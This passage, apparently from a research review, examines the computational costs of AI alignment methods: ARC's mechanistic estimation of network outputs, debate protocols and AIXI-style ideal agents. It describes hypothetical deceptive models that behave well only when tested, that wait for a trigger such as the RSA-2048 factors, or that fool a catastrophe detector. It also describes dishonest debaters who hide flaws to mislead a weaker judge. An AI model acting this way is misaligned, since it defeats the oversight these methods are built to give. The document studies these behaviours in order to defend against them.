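1. *G* takes at most a constant multiple of *t*/ε², where *t* is the time the network takes to process one input.
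2. E[(*G* − μ(*c*))²] ≤ ε² E[*v*(*c*)], where E is an average over contexts.
3. *G* is "mechanistic".

Sampling with 1/ε² runs takes time *t*/ε² and has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance. The first two conditions therefore require the estimator to be as accurate as sampling in about the same time. For example, if ε is 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25 and the estimator's typical error can be at most 0.005.

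The context prevents the explanation from just being the right answer, which the estimator would copy. A short explanation can't contain a separate answer for every possible context, so it has to describe something about how the network works.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator has to deduce the network's average output from its structure, without ever assuming that the inputs it hasn't checked resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs (20 bits each), and a rough argument from its structure predicts an average output of 0. The estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100 in 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it has no structural reason to expect more ones than the 100 it found. If the network does always output 1, ARC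 believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator needs that explanation to get the right answer.

This rule makes sense for a machine that might behave well only during tests, though it would be strange to apply it to most machines. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by the researcher Mike Winer, applies it to every part of a network as well as to the whole. An estimator may still choose cases at random to examine closely, as long as it doesn't assume that the other cases are like them.

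ARC defends the principle by arguing that a surprising average must have a cause. For example, suppose each letter in the logical formula "(A and B) and (B and C)" is true half the time. Treating the two brackets as independent gives a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8 because both brackets contain B, and an explanation can include this fact.

Sometimes part of the answer is due to chance. Suppose only the first 10 bits of a circuit's input affect its output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of the 1,024 possible combinations. Given an explanation that only these 10 bits matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 cases. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to tell 49 per cent from 50. If the estimator has time to check only 512 cases, it assumes that the circuit outputs 1 on half of the rest. Its typical error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022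 for 512 random samples. Because the advantage can be this small, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimators can match sampling in general.

Merely matching sampling would not help with rare catastrophes. If the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million and ε is 0.01, the second condition allows a typical error of one in 100,000, which is ten times the probability. An estimator that always output zero would satisfy the condition at that tolerance. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The alignment scheme depends on this expectation being correct, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

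### Explaining a network while it trains

The principle says that a good explanation exists, but an explanation that nobody can find is useless. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". A training algorithm *T* starts from a random seed, which settles the initial weights and the random choices of training data, and produces the weights θ. ARC conjectures that for every *T* there is an explaining algorithm that starts from the same seed and produces a good enough explanation π, with

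time(explaining) ≤ *k* × time(training)

for some constant *k*. The conditions on the estimator stay the same, except that the error is now an average over seeds as well as contexts.

The explaining algorithm would track the training and extend the explanation as gradient descent builds new structure into the weights. Winer's rough idea is that whenever the model learns a fact, the algorithm adds it to the explanation. If the model later planned something harmful using science unknown to people, as in the transistor attack on the SmartVault, the estimate of catastrophe would reflect that science.

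"Train and explain" contains a competitiveness requirement written as a formula. If cost means computing time, the benchmark costs *C*(*T*) = time(training). The aligned version has to do the training and the explaining, so

*C*(*A*(*T*)) ≤ (1 + *k*) × *C*(*T*)

This is the cost half of the requirement, with δ equal to *k*. The words "for every" make it demanding, because it must hold whatever training algorithm developers choose.

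The performance half is easier to meet at first, because watching a network train doesn't change the network. Winer expects that developers would, for economic reasons, use the explanation to align an ordinary neural network and then deploy that network. The network could lose some performance when they train it to avoid catastrophes. ARC's summary of its latest results, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), acknowledges that a model trained this way might devote some of its capacity to avoiding rare dangers, leaving less for other abilities.

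*Competing with sampling* puts the alignment tax at 100 per cent (*k* = 1) if finding the explanation takes as long as finding the weights, and calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". A $100 million training run would then cost $200 million. That is a small price for society, but it is at the very top of the range that Christiano's 2022 forecasts imply developers would pay, and far above Alfour's. However, the two algorithms can run in parallel, so a developer with enough extra computers might lose little of its lead in time.

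The 100 per cent covers only the search for the explanation. Developers would also have to run the estimator, probably many times, because they want to train the model against its estimates. If every training step included an estimate that took as much compute as the step itself, the total would be three times the benchmark's compute instead of twice. The formula also doesn't fix *k* at 1. It would hold with a *k* of 50, and Christiano had already warned that a proof of a "bounded" overhead can hide a difference of this size.

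A constant share also falls short of Christiano's earlier standard of a sublinear overhead, because it never shrinks. The formula sets only an upper limit, so an explaining algorithm that used less computation would satisfy it too. But ARC's idea is to update the explanation with each step of gradient descent, which suggests that doubling the number of steps would about double the work of explaining. If so, an overhead of 100 per cent would stay at 100 per cent however large AI systems became, and developers would need a law or an agreement to make them all accept it.

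### Why the estimator takes the explanation on trust

The requirement has already influenced which version of the principle ARC prefers. The conditions don't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation, so a false explanation could mislead it. A natural response would be to demand an explanation that the estimator can verify.

A trained network can be hard to explain because training may have selected its weights for being unusual. If a network behaves like a random table of 0s and 1s, its average output will usually be very close to one half. But a training algorithm could try a huge number of settings of θ and keep the one whose average is furthest from one half. An explaining algorithm that tracked this search could report what happened, but it couldn't give a short proof, because the table has no structure for the proof to use.

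An estimator that doesn't accept the report has to discover the odd average by checking entries. With |θ| standing for the size of the weights, the most extreme of all the possible tables has a squared deviation roughly |θ| times as large as a typical one. To do as well as sampling on such a table, the estimator may need about |θ| times as many checks. The time limit for verifiable explanations would therefore be

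|θ| × *t*/ε²

up to a constant. For a model with a trillion parameters, this is at least a trillion times the original limit. If an estimate that trusts the explanation took ten seconds, one that checked it could take more than 300,000 years on the same computers. The post's author likes this version less, partly because he doesn't expect anyone to be able to afford the extra factor.

He also thinks that "train and explain" doesn't need verification, because it would already guarantee accurate estimates on average over the randomness in training. This is a change from ARC's older plans. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treated the search for explanations as a well-posed problem because it assumed a verifier was available. Without a verifier, a regulator who received only the finished weights and an explanation would have to trust whoever ran the explaining algorithm.

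### Results on random problems

ARC has mostly worked on problems with random parameters, which need no explanation because there is no learned structure to describe. The first problem was to find, for *k* random directions in *n*-dimensional space, the probability that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This is also the probability that every unit in a random one-layer network is active.

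ARC's algorithm considers one direction at a time. After each step, it replaces its running description with the best polynomial approximation of limited degree, to keep the description from becoming unmanageably long. Fitting the polynomial by ordinary regression, the obvious method, would exceed ARC's limit on computation because it takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, while sampling takes time proportional to 1/ε². With ε at 0.01, that is 100 million units of work against 10,000. ARC reduced the computation by building the approximations from Hermite polynomials, which are more convenient to work with.

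Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) extends the approach to counting the solutions of random logic problems. There too, the mechanistic methods roughly match or beat sampling, apart from logarithmic factors. ARC is further behind on the permanents of random matrices of 0s and 1s. (A permanent is a sum of products similar to a determinant, but without the minus signs.)

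The strongest results are about multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are simple networks where every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights, without running the networks on a single input. Their method is called cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve. In outline, the method works like this:

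1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The inputs are independent and Gaussian, so each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. Work out how multiplying by the first layer's weights changes the cumulants.
3. Work out how the activation function changes them. The usual one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. This step approximates the function with polynomials and drops cumulants above a chosen order *K*.
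4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the average at the end.

For example, a unit that adds three times one input to four times another has an average of 0 and a variance of 9 + 16 = 25. After ReLU, its output averages 5/√(2π), or about 2.0. Sampling would approach the same number gradually over many runs.

The approximations get more accurate as the network gets wider. With *n* units per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, so a higher *K* gives a more accurate answer on wide networks but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues proved that their best version reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². At a width of 256, their method would be 256 times faster, apart from constant factors. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and an ε² no larger than about 1/*n*².

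The constants get worse with depth, as their experiments on ReLU networks of width 256 show.

| Hidden layers | Best mechanistic methods compared with sampling, for the same amount of arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once *K* reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The new methods often took longer to run than sampling, since ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code. This is a fairly minor problem that better programming could probably fix. The decline with depth is more serious, and nobody yet knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks.

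The results on rare events are the most relevant to catastrophes. Wu and colleagues changed the final activation function so that it output 1 only when its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often this happened in networks with four hidden layers. They gave the mechanistic method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Its relative error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which is a hundred times rarer than one in 5,695. Sampling does worse than guessing zero at such low probabilities. The mechanistic method outperformed sampling and three other baselines until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

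The researchers also used their estimates for training. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, applying gradient descent to a mechanistic estimate of the loss instead of a loss measured on examples. This worked well but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns.

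### The estimation contest

In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the main rounds of a public contest to improve on these methods. Entrants wrote algorithms that estimate the average output of random MLPs within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

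The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the organisers then widened the networks to 1,024 units and cut them to 16 layers to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and ARC had not posted the results by 12 November.

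One entry from the first phase gives an idea of how much better sampling can improve estimates. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) replaced random inputs with a fixed, carefully spaced set, the same for every network, and scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference. The squared error was about 2.7 times lower, and the score also included a bonus for using less than the full budget.

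This outcome is evidence that depth is a real obstacle, since many people had a financial reason to overcome it. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, the claim that a good mechanistic method exists, because such a method could take longer than a few months to find. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* also offer separate prizes for ideas that improve understanding, and there ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. This is reasonable for ARC's purposes, since an estimator that wins by running the network on well-chosen inputs would be little use against a model that behaves well on all of those inputs.

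### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction, with random networks as the "base case", because every network starts out random. The "inductive step", which ARC expects to be much harder, would keep the estimate accurate after each step of training. Cumulant propagation keeps the low-order cumulants because they are the important ones in a wide random network. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all, so the explanation would have to include which ones matter.

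ARC has tried this on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and only the second is trained. ARC approximates the network with a polynomial and puts the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. It believes that an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC could approximate this sum by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for more ordinary sizes.

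Winer wrote in 2026 that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure, and that continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". ARC's best guess is that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the network. For AlphaZero, the game-playing program, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle a complete and very short description, but using it would mean repeating the whole training. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

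The finished weights may not be enough to find such a description. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. In the worst case, a network's weights could hide a dangerous algorithm this way, and studying them after training could not feasibly reveal it. This is ARC's main reason for wanting to watch training from the start.

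David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, pointed out that ARC might have to ask developers to start training again, because they often adapt an existing "base" model and ARC can't watch a training run that has already finished. If the base model cost $100 million and adapting it costs $10 million, the next product would ordinarily cost $10 million. Training and explaining everything from scratch, with *k* at 1, would cost $220 million, or 22 times as much. The tax is 100 per cent only if the developer was going to train a new model anyway.

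### Real-world data and ARC's critics

Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025) recommended three posts by Matolcsi about the difficulties in ARC's plans. His biggest worry about finding explanations is what he calls empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data. Nothing inside the network explains why they did, and an algorithm that looks for explanations should accept the fact without one. It should not accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" in the same way, because that could conceal deception.

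ARC planned to give the explaining algorithm a fixed computing budget and a score that rewards explaining the important things, and to let it choose what to explain. Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, calls the problem of choosing what to explain crucial and extremely hard, and says ARC didn't know how to solve it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A score that rewards deeper explanations might lead the algorithm to use its budget to rediscover Newton's theory. It could then use far more computation than training did and still never reach the facts about deception. This threatens the limit *k*, which is plausible only if the algorithm explains no more than the network has learned.

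There has been some progress on this since. A reply added to the post in 2026 describes purely computational systems as "a clean subproblem", where failure can't be blamed on empirical regularities. Winer proposes that ARC learn about the inputs by sampling them and reserve mechanistic methods for the model, because nobody can deduce facts such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. He argues that this is safe because training has shaped the model to look good to people, whereas nothing has shaped the outside world that way unless someone has tampered with the data. In a simple case, where the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown average, ARC would estimate the average from samples and then apply the estimator to the model. Winer adds that ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though he now sees it as a series of specific technical questions.

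Matolcsi also criticised the plan to estimate low probabilities. In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), he imagines a model that turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts in a trillion. If they always occur together, the figure is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, so even a perfect explanation of the model may not include it. ARC replied that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi found this reasonable for catching a model that is planning something, but doubted it would help predict ordinary misbehaviour, since the model probably does not know how often that will happen.

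Developers could instead use the estimate only as a number to minimise in training. Matolcsi thought this more promising, but the estimate would have to be very reliable, or training might lower the number without lowering the risk. A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that no test will contain. Christiano's example is a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen to be extremely hard to factorise. Those factors are astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of inputs that developers can construct today, so even a perfect estimate would be too small to affect training. ARC accepts that it needs a more sophisticated method for such cases, and Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

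When he wrote, ARC's first method for estimating low probabilities had performed worse than importance sampling, which tests the inputs most likely to cause the event and then corrects for that selection. The 2026 results on rare events improve on that, but they are for random networks with Gaussian inputs, where the problems of data and learned structure don't arise.

ARC has made less progress on the danger that a model will fool the catastrophe detector. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how mechanistic anomaly detection would work, and that work on it is mostly on hold. Without it, developers with an accurate estimate would know how often the detector will raise an alarm, but the model could do something catastrophic much more often than that.

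Matolcsi gave ARC's full plan a roughly zero chance of working, and said his former colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. Those estimates predate the results on random networks, which make the first stage of the plan look much more achievable. But most of Matolcsi's doubts were about the later stages.

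## Debate protocols that limit the honest side's computation

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question, a weaker judge (usually a person) decides who won, and the verdict becomes the reward that trains them. Debate works only with a network's answers, whereas ARC hopes to predict what a network will do from its weights. Debate meets the competitiveness requirement only if an honest system can win without using far more computation than the task itself takes.

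### The original game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic rules. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements. A judge picks the agent who gave the most useful true information, and the game is zero-sum.

One example debate is about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and doesn't have to compare every destination.

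In debate, the agents would learn by playing against copies of themselves, as AlphaZero did. The method depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this holds, honesty would be the best strategy and the agents would end up about as strong as AI trained without safety measures. They wanted safe methods to be "competitive with unsafe alternatives", and debate does not restrict the design of the network.

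They also proved that, with perfect play, debate lets an idealised judge who can do only a modest amount of computation settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. One such problem is counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to it. The debate then continues on that half. After about 200 rounds one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

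The judge's work is easy, but Alice has to know the true count. The best method the paper cites would take her about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) steps. The theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power, so it doesn't limit how much they need. An honest debater might answer a question quickly and still need an enormous calculation to refute a lie about it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) limited the computation available to both the honest debater and the judge. They considered a computation of *T* steps, such as a plan in ordinary language for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning. Some steps call for human judgement, such as whether a study has an obvious flaw. During training, the debaters predict people's judgements, and real people answer only the judge's questions.

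The table gives their limits, leaving out constant factors. *S* is the memory the computation uses, *l* is the length of a question put to people, and *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement.

| Type of debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | A constant number |
| With cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | A constant number |
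| With cross-examination, when people's answers vary | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

Cross-examination means questioning separate copies of a debater, which can't coordinate their answers. Suppose Alice writes out all million steps of a computation. Bob goes through them and names one he thinks is wrong, say step 617,204, and the judge checks only that step. Log₂ of a million is about 20, so the honest debater's limit is about 1 million × 20, or 20 million steps. If a question to people is 1,000 characters long, the judge's limit is about 1,000 × 20, or 20,000 steps.

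The honest side wins even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. If Alice is honest, every step is correct, and Bob can't refute a correct step however much computation he uses. If she is lying, at least one step doesn't follow, and an honest Bob can find it by repeating the work.

The "constant" number of human judgements can be very large when people disagree. In the caffeine example, Alice might say that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge has to ask enough people to estimate the true share. With the constants in the paper's protocol and *K* equal to 1, that takes about 20 million answers, which is more than people would need to carry out the whole million-step computation themselves. A version that the researchers checked with the proof assistant Lean has different constants. A practical protocol would presumably use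 far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't show how few.

Debate can also require extra computation after training. Irving and colleagues thought that a finished system could state its answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the second debater and trust the first one's output only if the second finds no error. If checking takes as much computation as the original work, this doubles the computation needed to run the system, which is an alignment tax of 100 per cent by Leike's measure.

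The most important restriction is that *T* counts the steps of an argument that people could check in full, given enough time, not the steps the AI takes to find the answer. If a model recognises a promising drug in 10,000 steps, using patterns it learned from data, but the shortest argument that people can follow has a million steps, an honest debater has to do at least 100 times as much work as the model did. Some of what the model has learned may have no argument short enough to be practical, as in the SmartVault counterexample, where gradient descent learns with fewer resources than it would take to teach people.

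The judge's reading time is probably a smaller problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for a calculation with *s* simple logic operations, the judge has to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million operations. This result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation.

### Obfuscated arguments

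Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work, which debaters can reduce by breaking a claim into parts and examining only one of them, as in the prime-counting game. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people tried this on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

The clearest example uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that no range contains one. Bob knows that at least one of her ten statements is false. To identify a false one, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that for a large enough number. If he guesses, he will probably choose a true statement and lose.

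The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument, because an honest one may look the same. In both cases, one debater says the argument holds and the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building the dishonest kind. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong, then uses it to support the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has many false assumptions to build on.

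They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it. Debate might then verify arguments too long for people to check alone, but those arguments may still have to be small compared with the computation used in training. A developer who has enough computation to check every step hardly needs debate, since both sides could write out their full arguments for a model trained to imitate a human checker.

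Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem in much this way, by making the debater write everything out.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. A round goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true.
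3. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimates turn out to be inconsistent in the direction she named. In the last round, the comparison is with human judgement.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each statement has a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably choose a range where he is badly wrong. If she does the same thing in the next round, his typical error falls to about 1 per cent. She therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

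Bob could abuse this freedom by casting a little doubt on every part of a true argument. To prevent this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be *stable*. If each sub-claim has at most a probability *p* of being changed from its true answer, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × *p* of changing, however the changes are correlated. A low ρ means that no small set of sub-claims decides the outcome.

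Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and each study depends on 99 smaller claims of the same kind, and so on for five levels. Training then needs roughly ρ⁵ debates before it gets a useful signal.

| How the evidence stands at each level | ρ | ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the studies support the claim | About 4 | About 1,000 |
| 50 of the 99 studies support it | 50 | About 310 million |
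| All 99 parts have to be true | 99 | About 9.5 billion |

The result in the last row is no better than a random search of the whole argument. Mathematical proofs often fall into this case, since one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could hand such steps to a proof checker like Lean and keep debate for less exact evidence.

A true argument must be stable to win, but a false one loses whether or not it is stable. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when she is right. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but it reduces performance because training can't reward correct answers that depend on delicate reasoning.

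The paper describes Bob's computation as comparable to Alice's, but the theorem's limit on it contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims, about 10 billion for ten, and more than 10⁹¹ for 99. Alice therefore has to split claims into very few parts at a time. Each extra level also multiplies the limit by about ρ², because Bob's estimates have to be more precise. A trained Bob might need much less computation than these upper limits.

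The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using a version of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step. Nobody would have those answers in practice, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator. If the estimator is good and Alice can't find stable arguments whose parts she can answer, her average reward stays below a known level, so developers could see that training had not worked. A poor estimator might let a dishonest Alice earn a high reward, which would hide the failure. The result also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to a particular question.

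The current version, from July 2026, corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

### A lower limit on the cost

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice now has to say which sub-claims are true, and Bob calculates how much the conclusion depends on each. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those the conclusion depends on more.

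If Alice counts two thirds of the studies as support and the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those studies don't really support it. Even without knowing which ones they are, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one. Over five levels, his chance of catching her is at least about one in 1,000 per debate. If the debate is repeated a few thousand times, he will very likely catch her. This holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

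An honest Alice has to answer all 99 sub-claims at each of the five levels, so one debate takes 495 answers, plus the work of finding the splits. If each sub-claim is as hard as the original question, the debate takes about 500 times as much computation as answering that question once.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a "black box", which people and programs can question but not look inside. If Bob and the judge together consult it *m* times, some set of changed judgements will always reverse the conclusion while having a probability of at most *m*/ρ⁵ of being noticed. To be right 90 per cent of the time in the example, they need at least 820 consultations, counting Bob's own predictions of what people would say. Debate with fewer consultations would therefore need some knowledge of how human judgement works, or arguments with a lower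 ρ or fewer levels.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second debater. Its protocols work if the answer stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. If that share is 1 per cent, one version needs on the order of 100 judgements, provided the system can't break the cryptography the protocol uses. This could remove the need to train an opponent, and it doesn't depend on one of two systems being honest. But the whole computation has to be laid out at the start, whereas debaters can choose how to split a claim as they go.

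### What debate training costs

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, using prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. Training the largest for 120 rounds took four days on an expensive graphics processor. None of the models clearly learned. In the smallest, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover barely changed.

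The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient descent can learn, and say that it isn't merely a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't really establish that, because they also list small models and short debates among the likely causes. The provers often produced sub-claims that had little to do with the original claim, so they are a poor test of a theorem that assumes debaters can split up an argument sensibly.

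Other measurements come from cooperative debate, in which copies of a model discuss a problem to get a better answer. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports 0.73 to 1.68 GPU hours for its method, compared with 0.075 to 0.58 for one method without debate and 2.2 to 7.7 for another. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), a model trained on debates for 125 steps did better in later debates than one trained in the ordinary way for 200 steps. These results suggest that generating debates need not take a prohibitive amount of computation, but neither method involves a debater who is trying to deceive a weaker judge.

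Debate also takes up the judge's time, which Irving and colleagues wanted to save by training a model to predict the human verdict. Model judges seem to vary a lot in how well they work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, although the second change could be due to chance. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier comparison of four oversight games found that debate did best for a given gap in ability, but that every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

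A full alignment method would need more than a debate protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also requires good human input, guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour, and training that continues while the system is in use. This continued training is an ongoing expense. Even with all of these, the sketch covers only settings where no single mistake is disastrous.

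The theorems limit the cost of arguing honestly relative to the cost of solving or checking a task. The competitiveness requirement compares the costs of whole training procedures, and the theorems do not involve *C*(*T*), the cost of the unaligned benchmark. Suppose the benchmark costs $100 million, including $20 million for reinforcement learning. If debate makes that stage five times as expensive, the total rises to $180 million, an overhead of 80 per cent. If reinforcement learning accounts for only $2 million of the benchmark's cost, the overhead is 8 per cent.

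## Whether theories of ideal agents can state the requirement

Some results about ideal agents look closer to the competitiveness requirement than the debate theorems do. Typically, they show that a certain agent does at least as well as every rival in some set, called the comparator class. Whether such a theorem could express the requirement depends on which rivals are in the class, how many resources the agent needs to run, and whether the theorem accounts for the resources needed to produce it.

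### Agents that ignore the cost of thinking

Much of this work starts from AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter (2003) describes in detail in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. In each cycle, the agent acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. A program of *n* bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights.

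Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. It is also uncomputable, which means that no computer could run it, however fast. The theory deliberately separates the data an agent needs from the computation it needs. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a code that people can break only by finding the two prime factors of a very large number. The instruction "find the factors, then decrypt" makes a very short program, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but the theory ignores running time, so it can't help a developer decide whether one training procedure costs 10 per cent more than another.

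Some demands are too strong even for agents with unlimited computation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of the demand that an agent eventually act optimally in every environment of a broad class. It proves that no agent meets the strong version. Whether an agent can meet the weak version depends on how much it values future rewards, and an agent that does meet it is uncomputable.

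Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, competes with a smaller class of rivals. It considers only programs that are at most *l* bits long and take at most *t* steps per cycle. It works like this:

1. Before acting, it goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their own future reward.
2. It discards any program longer than *l* bits.
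3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to *t* steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come.
4. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

By these estimates, AIXI*tl* is at least as good as any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. But it has to run about 2ˡ programs, so the time per cycle grows as *t* × 2ˡ. The table assumes that *t* steps take a millionth of a second.

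| Program length *l* | Programs to run | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 50 bits | About 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 bits | About 10³⁰ | 40 million billion years |

A hundred bits is about 12 characters of text. A one-kilobyte program is still tiny, but the number of possible programs of that size has more than 2,400 digits.

Producing AIXI*tl* does take computation, because step 1 searches through proofs. If the proofs are *m* bits long, this search takes time proportional to *m*² × 2ᵐ. A proof about a program is usually much longer than the program, so Hutter expects the search to take far longer than all the cycles that follow.

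The comparator class also leaves out large neural networks, the rivals that matter most to developers. Such a network takes up trillions of bits, and nobody knows how to prove that one never overestimates its future reward. Hutter lists a similar limitation, which is that a program may produce good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them.

### A good guarantee with a useless constant

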